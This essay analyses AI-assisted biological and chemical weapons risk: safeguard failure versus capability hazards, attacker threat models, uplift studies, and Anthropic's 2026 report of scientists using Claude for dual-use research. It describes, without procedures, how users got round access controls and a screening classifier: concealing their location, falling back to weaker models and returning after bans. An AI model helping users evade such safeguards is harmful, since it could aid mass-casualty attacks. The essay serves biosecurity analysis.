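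Developers' safety arguments sometimes rely on this separation. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues (2025) model what would happen if safeguards stopped working. They assume that the assistant would then behave as it did before the safeguards were added, which makes sense only if the capability is still there. Chin likewise names the hazard as a model with CBRN capabilities, the event as the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence as mass injury and death. Chin admits that deciding which source of risk to call the hazard is somewhat subjective, and chooses the capability because it is dual use.

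A capability hazard and a failed safeguard also need different remedies. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, the company can retrain it, add a second check, or watch for people who keep making such requests. None of this changes what the model could do if those measures failed too. To address the capability, the company has to measure it, then decide whether the model should have it and who should be able to use it. A company that treats every harmful answer as a bug could spend years improving refusals without making those decisions.

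### Who writes the specification

This reply is weaker than it looks, because whether the assistant worked or failed still depends on its specification, which the developer usually writes. When it answered the man who hid his purpose, the assistant worked correctly if its specification was "answer scientific questions correctly" or "refuse when a conversation reveals a harmful purpose". The same answer was a failure if the specification was "never help anyone make a weapon".

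A developer may have reasons to prefer a narrow or a broad specification. After an attack, a company could point to a narrow one and say that its product worked and the user alone was to blame. Before a release, it might prefer a broad one, which lets it treat the problem as a list of bugs to fix and avoid the awkward question of whether to sell the model. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) warns against judging whether a product works by the vendor's claims, since meeting the vendor's specification may not be enough to solve the problem at hand. Wisakanto and colleagues see a similar danger in safety cases, whose writers can choose a context narrower than the one in which people will use the system, and so exclude some of the risks by definition.

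With machine learning, the specification itself may be unclear. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) uses a dialogue to discuss how Google Translate once turned "Russia" into "Mordor", the evil realm in Tolkien's novels. On one view, the program made no error because it followed the specification of its learning algorithms. On another, the real specification must have been to translate accurately, but that is closer to a marketing slogan. "Never help anyone make a weapon" has the same problem, since it states a worthy aim that the assistant can't reliably meet. Formal verification, a way of proving that a program matches its specification, wouldn't settle the matter because, as *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) points out, it doesn't address whether the specification captures what the designer intended.

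An analyst can reduce this problem by running the test twice. The first run uses the specification as written, preferably in a version dated before the incident. In the second, the analyst leaves out every safeguard and considers what the system could do for a malicious user if everything else worked. A developer can't change the result of the second run by rewording the rule about refusals. People can still argue over what counts as a safeguard, but they have less room to do so. For example, if the company had left certain material out of the training data and the model had never learned it, there would be no capability to find in the second run, whether or not the omission counted as a safeguard.

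### Why reliability cuts both ways

The wrong answer that defeated a malicious user gave the public some accidental protection, and developers remove such protection as they make their models more accurate. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. If the user follows the assistant's advice at every step, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

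At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%. At 0.95, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Improving accuracy by 15 percentage points at each step therefore raises the chance of success by nearly 50 points. The calculation is the same whatever the user's purpose. If 100 honest users and ten malicious ones attempted such tasks, the number of honest users who succeeded would rise from about 11 to about 60, and the number of malicious ones from about one to about six.

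There is some evidence for this pattern outside biology. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that AI agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would therefore have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the ten-step example, the half-life is about three steps at an accuracy of 0.80 and between 13 and 14 steps at 0.95. Ord thinks the fit hints that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any subtask fails the whole task, but adds that nobody knows whether the model applies to other kinds of task.

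*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of different lengths and argues that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. One model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks four times as long, where independent errors would give about 33%. But the average across all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where independent errors would give about 34%. Applying this calculation to an average is rough, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any general claim that success falls faster than independent errors would predict.

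The success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts because errors aren't independent. If errors cluster in a few bad attempts, more of the other attempts have none, and the success rate is higher. If a model becomes less accurate as a task gets longer, the rate is lower. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors compound over long tasks as an open research question. The figures of 11% and 60% are therefore best read as an illustration of how small improvements add up, not as a forecast for any real task.

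The calculation also leaves out errors that the user catches, and these affect who gains most from a better model. Suppose an expert notices and corrects nine errors in ten. With the less accurate assistant, her effective accuracy per step is 0.98, and she finishes the ten-step task about 82% of the time. With the better one, she finishes about 95% of the time. A novice who catches no errors goes from 11% to 60%. The novice gains much more because the expert was already correcting most of the errors herself.

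These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two users is plausible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a laboratory trial, suggests that experts can judge a model's output critically, whereas novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the participants who had models generally deferred to them, and only 12% rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help. So greater reliability helps honest and malicious users equally only if they are equally skilled. A more accurate model would help a malicious beginner more than an honest specialist who already checks her work.

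The calculation also leaves out that some mistakes are obvious when an experiment fails, so the user can try again, and that some steps depend on practical skill that good advice can't supply. It also assumes that both users get an answer. A safeguard that stopped malicious users without hindering honest ones would break the link between the two success rates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has this aim for dual-use capabilities, blocking misuse while keeping the benefits.

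### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

Even a correct classification can leave out the people who made the harm likely. Suppose the company knew that its assistant's refusals often failed but released it anyway because a competitor was about to launch a similar one. If a user then got help with a weapon, an investigator could call it misuse and blame the user, or call it a malfunction and blame the failed refusal. Neither description includes the company's decision to release the assistant, the kind of earlier cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to examine.

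In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that this omission does real damage. He thinks most existential risk from AI (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) comes from incentives, as with climate change. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that somebody intended evil. He expects most of the danger to come from people who are somewhat selfish, rather than unlucky or malicious, and are willing to accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

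*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) supports him, noting that "misuse" implies a deliberate act and so leaves out failures that come from oversights. Writing about AI risks also suggests that competition fits the usual headings badly. Slattery and colleagues found that misuse risks were consistently coded as human and intentional, but for competitive dynamics, no single combination of cause and intent covered more than 38% of the risks.

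Several people who replied to Krueger's post thought he had misread the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Another reply noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. A third warned against putting "recklessness" in the name of a risk, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the risk had nothing to do with them, and people would argue about psychology instead of the AI's properties.

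These replies are convincing about the word but don't address the main complaint. Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to using the two terms as if they covered everything, and less to either term itself. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a finer scale, borrowed from law. It runs from intended harm to side effects that someone knew would happen, recklessness (they knew harm was possible), negligence (they should have known), and finally accident (nobody could have been expected to foresee the harm). A company that knew its model's refusals often failed would be reckless on this scale, though a court would also ask whether the risk was justified. A company that never tested the refusals would be negligent.

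*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as another category alongside accident and misuse. An analyst can then classify the assistant's failed refusal as before and separately record the pressure to release the assistant. This avoids having to decide which category a case mostly belongs to, which is often impossible when malice, incompetence and bad incentives all contributed.

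Classifying a hazard still helps in choosing remedies, as long as nobody treats the classification as a finding about blame. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that misuse, organisational failure and competition may need different safeguards. Better training data might have prevented the chemist's injury, for example, but it would not have reduced a company's fear of its competitors.

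Classifying cases also lets people count them, but the totals depend on which cases become known. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real incidents involving language models, attributes 76% of the incidents to flaws in the models, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. It concludes that the models' own limitations are the main risk for companies that deploy them. That may well be true of the incidents companies face most often, but a collection of failures is a poor source of evidence about capability hazards, because a malicious user who got a correct answer would have no reason to report it.

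## Identifying who research assistance could help, and what would still stop them

So far, a language model that knows a lot about biology can contribute to a weapon only through someone who acts on its answers, so the level of concern should depend on who that person might be. A threat model for research assistance describes who might cause harm, by what general path, and what they lack. What they lack matters most here, because a language model can only help with something a person is missing. For example, a clear explanation of a journal article won't provide a laboratory to someone who lacks one, and it is unnecessary for the virologist who wrote the article.

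Threat models in policy documents stay general. An entry might describe a person with a chemistry degree who works alone, wants to make a known poison, and has never handled anything so toxic. That is enough detail for an analyst to assess what an AI research assistant could and couldn't help this person do. Adding a recipe for the poison would create a new hazard without improving the analysis.

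### What a model could contribute

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) identified five ways a model might help someone produce a weapon. It could brainstorm a production process, diagnose technical problems, write code to simulate a step, design parts, or send the designs to a manufacturer. Stewart thought brainstorming would add little because books and websites probably describe such processes already. He also thought restricting it would usually be disproportionate. He expected simulation code to help more, because designing reactors and missiles depends on computer modelling. The models of the time could not yet design or manufacture parts.

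People now dispute his judgement about brainstorming. The Greek news site Enikos reports that Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told The New York Times that a chatbot can give a malicious user much more than a web search can. The user can keep asking questions and get help with each problem as it comes up. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, similarly sees a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces.

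Stewart's questions about such help have lasted better than his answers. He asks whether the model produces anything relevant, whether it does something new or only repackages what is online, and whether it can pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. He also asks whether preventing the output would be reasonable, whether the law already restricts it, and whether anyone could control it in practice when some models are free to download. Whether the output is new or repackaged depends on who is using it. A specialist learns nothing from an overview of a field, but a beginner who didn't know which words to search for may learn a lot.

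The table is a rough guide to where help with literature, planning, data analysis and troubleshooting might matter.

| Who | What they probably lack | Where a model could help most | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Nearly everything except the motive | Explaining literature, planning | Materials, equipment, practical skill, testing, the risk of detection |
| Trained individual | Knowledge outside one specialty, colleagues, time | Troubleshooting, planning in unfamiliar fields | Materials, private use of equipment, testing, colleagues who notice |
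| Well-resourced group or state | Speed, and answers that nobody has yet | Data analysis, choosing between experiments | Testing, large-scale production, delivery, exposure |

Public discussion concentrates on the top and bottom rows. Enikos' *MI5* relates that after a speech about the threat by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, experts in The Guardian distinguished poorly trained individuals and terrorist groups from organisations and states that already have laboratories. Trained individuals get less attention, though there may be good reason to worry about them.

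### Novices

Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will give people who have the motive the skill they lack. He says that renting a powerful model gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average, and that there may be many of them.

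A model could save such a person a lot of reading by explaining unfamiliar terms, putting the stages of a project in order, and answering the same question repeatedly. The person would still have to do the practical work. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told The Guardian that information is only part of the problem. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, she said significant obstacles remain: practical experience, access to biological materials and specialised equipment, experimental validation, large-scale production and methods of dispersal.

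Practical experience may be the hardest of these to judge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says textbooks alone can't teach the essential skill of knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told The Guardian that such knowledge was essential to past state weapons programmes, which had far more money than any novice. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is among the works that argue analysts rely too heavily on this barrier, and only measurement can settle the dispute.

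A novice may also be unable to tell whether he has made what he wanted, and a chatbot can't examine it for him. He has a fair chance of poisoning or infecting himself. Every purchase and accident gives someone else a chance to notice, and these chances add up the longer he takes. A model that shortens the project could therefore make detection less likely, even if it gives him no help in avoiding it.

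For these reasons, the novice in most threat models is trying to reproduce an existing pathogen or toxin. Inventing a new one would add a research problem to the novice's other difficulties.

### People with some training

A hospital doctor, a laboratory technician and a graduate chemist can each do some of the work but not all of it. The chemist may easily follow a paper in her own field but struggle with one on microbiology. A model can fill such gaps quickly, and even a fairly unreliable one may help her because she can catch some of its mistakes. She can also describe a failed experiment precisely enough to get useful troubleshooting advice.

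A trained individual may have legitimate access to equipment and some materials. But to use them for a secret project, she would have to work in front of colleagues and under her employer's rules. If she worked at home instead, she would lose most of the advantage. She would also still have to test the result. These obstacles don't make an attack impossible, but they are more often institutional than intellectual, so a threat model that describes her only as "an expert" will miss them.

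Real people can be hard to place in these groups, as one alleged plot shows. In 2025, police in India investigated a doctor and several others on suspicion of planning an attack with ricin, a deadly toxin from the castor bean. According to a Guardian report relayed by Digi24, the suspects had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about producing it. A doctor has scientific training but not necessarily experience in producing toxins, so he could be a trained individual in one respect and a novice in another.

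If the police are right, the case is evidence that would-be attackers tried AI tools, but not that the tools helped them. To find out whether they helped, an investigator would need to know which systems the suspects used, what they asked, whether the answers were correct, what the suspects did with them, and what they could have found with an ordinary search engine.

### Groups and states with laboratories

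Lentzos thinks the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have the necessary resources. AI could help their researchers identify genetic changes that would make a pathogen more harmful. She told The Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. A well-equipped team can test a suggestion and return with better data, whereas a novice has to take it on trust.

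Research assistance might help some states. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, states as fact that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. He wants to deny their researchers access to the most capable models.

Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich is more sceptical than Lentzos. He told The Guardian that AI won't make much difference to people who mean harm if they already have the materials and the facilities. That may depend on the weapon. A state may need no advice to reproduce a known weapon, because its own scientists know how. But if it wants a new one, its scientists will have questions they can't yet answer, and a model could help them decide which experiments to try first. Anthropic's risk reporting has a separate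 threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons, which makes sense if the people AI would help with those weapons are different from the people it would help with known ones.

Detection is a weaker barrier for a state than for an individual, since a state can classify the work and guard the building. The Soviet Union secretly continued a large programme after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of it, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a similar programme might ask an AI for help without any malice, honestly describing her work as vaccine research but mistaken about what her employer wants it for.

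### How the weapon changes the barriers

Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle for some weapons than for others. Stewart describes nuclear weapons production as a chain that runs from mining and milling uranium through enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactor operation and reprocessing to the design and manufacture of the weapon. Each step requires its own scientific and engineering skills, and many require large industrial plants. A model might write simulation code for one step, but its user would still need to obtain uranium.

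Pačesa uses the same point to argue that biological weapons are hard to make. He told The Guardian that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb, but asked where the graduate would get the uranium. He thinks the same is true of biological weapons. The comparison holds for skill and facilities, but not for quantity. Every additional kilogram of uranium has to pass through the plant, whereas bacteria and viruses reproduce under the right conditions, and some occur in nature. Controlling the total amount of material is therefore a strong defence against nuclear weapons but a much weaker one against biological weapons, where knowing what to do with a small amount matters more.

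A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It requires much less design work than a nuclear bomb, so a model has less to explain. The main obstacles are obtaining enough strongly radioactive material, which a chatbot can't supply, and handling it without being badly injured.

Chemical weapons fall somewhere between biological and nuclear ones. Synthesising a nerve agent takes chemical knowledge, and a model could provide some of it. But a nerve agent doesn't multiply after release, so an attacker who wants to harm more people needs more of it, along with more ingredients and equipment. Toxins such as ricin count as biological weapons because living things produce them, but they resemble chemicals in that they don't reproduce or spread from one person to another.

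An analyst who assesses "CBRN" as one threat will therefore get a muddled answer, because the same quality of scientific advice could remove a serious obstacle in one of the four areas and a trivial one in another. This difference is probably one reason AI developers have concentrated on biology.

### Assisted capability

Sienicki and Sienicki put the person, the model and their circumstances into a single expression:

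assisted capability = *f*(user's own capability, model's capability, outside access)

The *f* stands for some rule that combines the three inputs. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the rule, and they say the expression is schematic and not calibrated, so nobody can use it to calculate a result. They also don't assume that help always improves performance. A novice who follows confident bad advice might do worse than he would alone.

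Outside access could include software, databases or a laboratory that will carry out instructions. It belongs in the expression because it can change how useful the other two inputs are. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, says that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that aren't obvious when developers evaluate either alone. A developer that tests its model without the tools could therefore underestimate what a user with those tools could do.

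Who gains most depends heavily on the missing rule. Suppose success requires adequate knowledge, practical skill, and materials and equipment, the chances of having each are independent, and the model improves only the knowledge. The chance of success is then the product of the three chances. All the numbers here are invented.

| Who | Knowledge, without and with a model | Skill | Materials and equipment | Chance of success, without and with a model | Gain in percentage points |
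|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1%, 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Trained individual | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.5%, 13.5% | 6.0 |
| State, known weapon | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 85.5%, 87.3% | 1.8 |
| State, new weapon | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 18%, 36% | 18.0 |

The novice's chance of success quadruples but is still tiny. The trained individual's chance less than doubles, but it rises by 20 times as many percentage points. Lentzos and Pačesa could both be right about the state, since the model helps it little with a known weapon but a good deal with a new one.

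The number of people trying also matters. If 1,000 such novices tried, the model would add about three successes, compared with 0.6 if ten trained people tried. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a confident claim that novices or trained people are the greater danger usually relies on a guess about how many of each are trying.

Multiplication is also a guess. It implies that no amount of knowledge can make up for a missing laboratory, which seems about right, but it implies the same about missing skill. If good troubleshooting advice doubled the novice's practical skill to 0.10, his chance of success would double again, to 0.8%. If advice could largely replace skill, the table's estimate for him would be badly wrong.

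### Five cases from real use

The main evidence on who is actually asking for help comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. The classifier mentioned in the table is a separate program that Anthropic uses to screen conversations for dangerous biology.

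| Research | What Claude did, or was asked to do | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread better and evade immunity | Write a grant application; later, edit research documents | Blocked the application |
| Adaptation of highly pathogenic avian influenza to mammals | Help with literature, planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work to weaker models |
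| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Draft a complete grant application | Didn't block it |
| Venom molecules as a source of painkillers and other medicines, with possible use as paralysing agents | Help build a catalogue and a design program | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research and write progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

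Everyone in the five cases was a working scientist, and Anthropic says it doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries. All five projects could have had a peaceful purpose, such as a vaccine, a treatment or early warning of a pandemic. The combination of the research with other signs worried the company. The first application, for example, described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the toxin redesign case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some toxins and proteins vague in official progress reports.

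Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the scientists concealed who or where they were, but Anthropic doesn't offer its services in their regions, so a scientist there with an innocent project would have had to do the same. Vague progress reports might also reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. A reader can't infer a weapons programme from the concealment alone, though Anthropic had more context than it published and may have had good reasons for its suspicions.

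The avian influenza case contains the only clear estimate of uplift. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifier blocked such work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited and substantially lower than a more capable model would have provided. That estimate doesn't apply to the other four cases. In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft the hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingencies for a grant application in about an hour. The experiment itself would still have to be carried out, but the laboratory reported having high-containment facilities, so materials and equipment would have been less of an obstacle than for most people.

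Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and says that only some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up real research. The company takes its cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get round its access controls to use Claude for it, but not as evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

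Press accounts were less careful. Ortutay (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company had blocked efforts by "bad actors", and Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* described all five cases as attempted "malicious activity". Anthropic invited this by including the cases in a misuse report whose introduction refers to threat actors. Yet the classifier let through most of the work in three of the five cases. Anthropic says this was by design for the venoms and toxins, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from reproducing known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The safeguard met its specification, so if any of that research had a harmful purpose, the help was a capability hazard rather than a safeguard failure.

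The company banned the accounts, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform through which the researchers had reached Claude was back within days. The platform later used more permissive models from other developers for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's refusal is only an inconvenience to a group like this, so a threat model that covers only one company's product will overestimate the effect of a refusal.

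There is no known outside check of the report, and the missing names would make one difficult. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing responsible, although it also admitted that banned users returned within days, which reflects poorly on it. It chose the five cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. Novices may therefore be trying even though none appear among the five. Their attempts may have been cruder and less interesting to write about, or the classifier may have stopped them.

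### How much today's chatbots add

Shortly after Anthropic's report appeared, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that chatbots such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on current biosecurity risk, according to Enikos. He approved of Anthropic's monitoring, provided that the company's account is accurate.

This is compatible with Lentzos's view that AI amplifies existing expertise, though people sometimes treat the two as conflicting. She is describing who benefits, while he is describing how much the total risk has changed. If few experts want to build a weapon, a tool that makes experts more productive may add little to the total risk for now. It would add much more if a government with many experts decided to use it to build one.

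The small number of known attacks offers limited comfort because, as Inglesby told The New York Times, nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, and how many people gave up because the work was too difficult. The reason an attack didn't happen matters because a model could help someone who would otherwise have given up, but not a plotter the police had already arrested.

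Endy qualifies his own view, because he thinks models trained directly on biological data could change the situation as they improve. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, used one such model, Evo 2, to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. The model generated hundreds of thousands of candidate genomes, of which 16 led to working viruses. Scientists needed a laboratory to find out which designs worked, and a chatbot user could not have done that from the text of the designs alone.

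## Measuring how much a model helps

Researchers cannot measure uplift directly by asking people to build a weapon with and without a model and seeing who succeeds, so they use safer substitutes. The simplest is a knowledge test, in which a model answers questions on its own. In a computer-based trial, people answer the questions, some with a model and some without. A laboratory trial, in which people do physical work with harmless materials, comes closest to what an attacker would have to do but takes the longest to arrange.

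### Knowledge tests

Much of the debate refers to the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

A low score on such a test is reassuring, since a model that knows less than a specialist probably can't replace one. METR explains that developers used low scores to help rule out danger until models overtook experts on most of the tests. A high score is harder to interpret. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick it from a list that also includes London, Paris and Rome. She adds that a model's skill at finding errors planted in a published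 procedure isn't direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. The test gives the model text that contains the error, but a user in the laboratory may not have noticed the error or mentioned it to the model.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that all the publicly described tests in this area had quickly become saturated, meaning that models did so well that the scores no longer revealed much. This included tests whose designers had tried hard to capture practical laboratory skill. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how difficult each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many tasks were no longer informative, but some still were, and models had recently gained most on difficult tasks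 that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide these gains because it mostly reflects the easy questions.

A model can also score high on tests and still have odd gaps. When SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of a model, the newer one beat earlier records on knowledge tests, but SecureBio also noted blind spots on dual-use topics.

A knowledge test is limited mainly because it leaves out the person using the model. A novice may not think of the right question or may not understand the answer. The model's score also does not show how well the same novice would have done with a search engine.

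### Trials on a computer

Measuring a language model's uplift requires a control group of people who do the same tasks without the model. This group usually has internet access.

RAND published an early exercise of this kind in 2024. Small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with one of two language models as well. Experts then scored the plans. Teams with one of the models scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain them. The models sometimes refused to help and are now long out of date, so the exercise is mainly of historical interest.

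*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect from models released in 2025. The researchers recruited 57 novices. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, using models for one task and only the internet for the next. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task with or without models. The questions came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

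Accuracy rose from about 5% in the control group to over 17% among novices with models, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Even the low end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect. The gain is large, although novices with models still got most answers wrong.

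Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no models. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, which may account for part of the novices' lead.

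Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices with models. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so novices may have lost some marks by overruling correct answers. But the novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

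Access to models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the help models give on other tasks may come from finding the right information. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

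Participants knew which group they were in, and ten people did all of the short-answer work. These problems are ordinary for a study of this size, and they can't easily explain such a large gap. The paper's suggestion that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge is a more serious problem, because the study involved no laboratory work. The researchers call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

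### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public laboratory trial of how much LLMs help novices in biology. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or were short.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The language models were from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety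 classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The researchers chose their primary endpoint, the outcome that serves as the main test, in advance so that no one could pick whichever result looked best afterwards. The endpoint was completing three core tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6%).

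The main result rests on only nine successful participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore probably have missed a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

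After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to analyze all five tasks in the trial together (the three core ones, a basic skills test and a measurement task). They estimated that a novice with models was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have moderately hindered novices or made them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed. The estimated probability that models helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis uses far more of the evidence than the primary endpoint, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose it late.

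Other results also suggest that models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. If models had no effect, chance would produce a gap in success that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored.

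Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

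The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and could practise at night, which the trial's rules forbade.

### How both results can be right

A reader who sees only the headlines might think that one of the two studies must be wrong. They measured different things.

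| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| What they had to produce | Answers and computer code | Physical results |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for a task | Eight weeks |
| Main result | Over 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Main weakness | No physical work | Too few finishers for a precise estimate |

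In the earlier estimates of assisted capability, a novice's knowledge improved greatly but his chance of success stayed tiny. A trial can easily miss such a small gain. Suppose that models triple the share of novices who arrive at a sound plan, from 20% to 60%, but only one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. The share who finish then rises from 2% to 6%. In two groups of 75, one or two people would succeed without models and four or five with them, a difference the trial couldn't distinguish from chance. A laboratory trial can therefore fail to detect an effect even when models are as useful as the computer-based study suggests.

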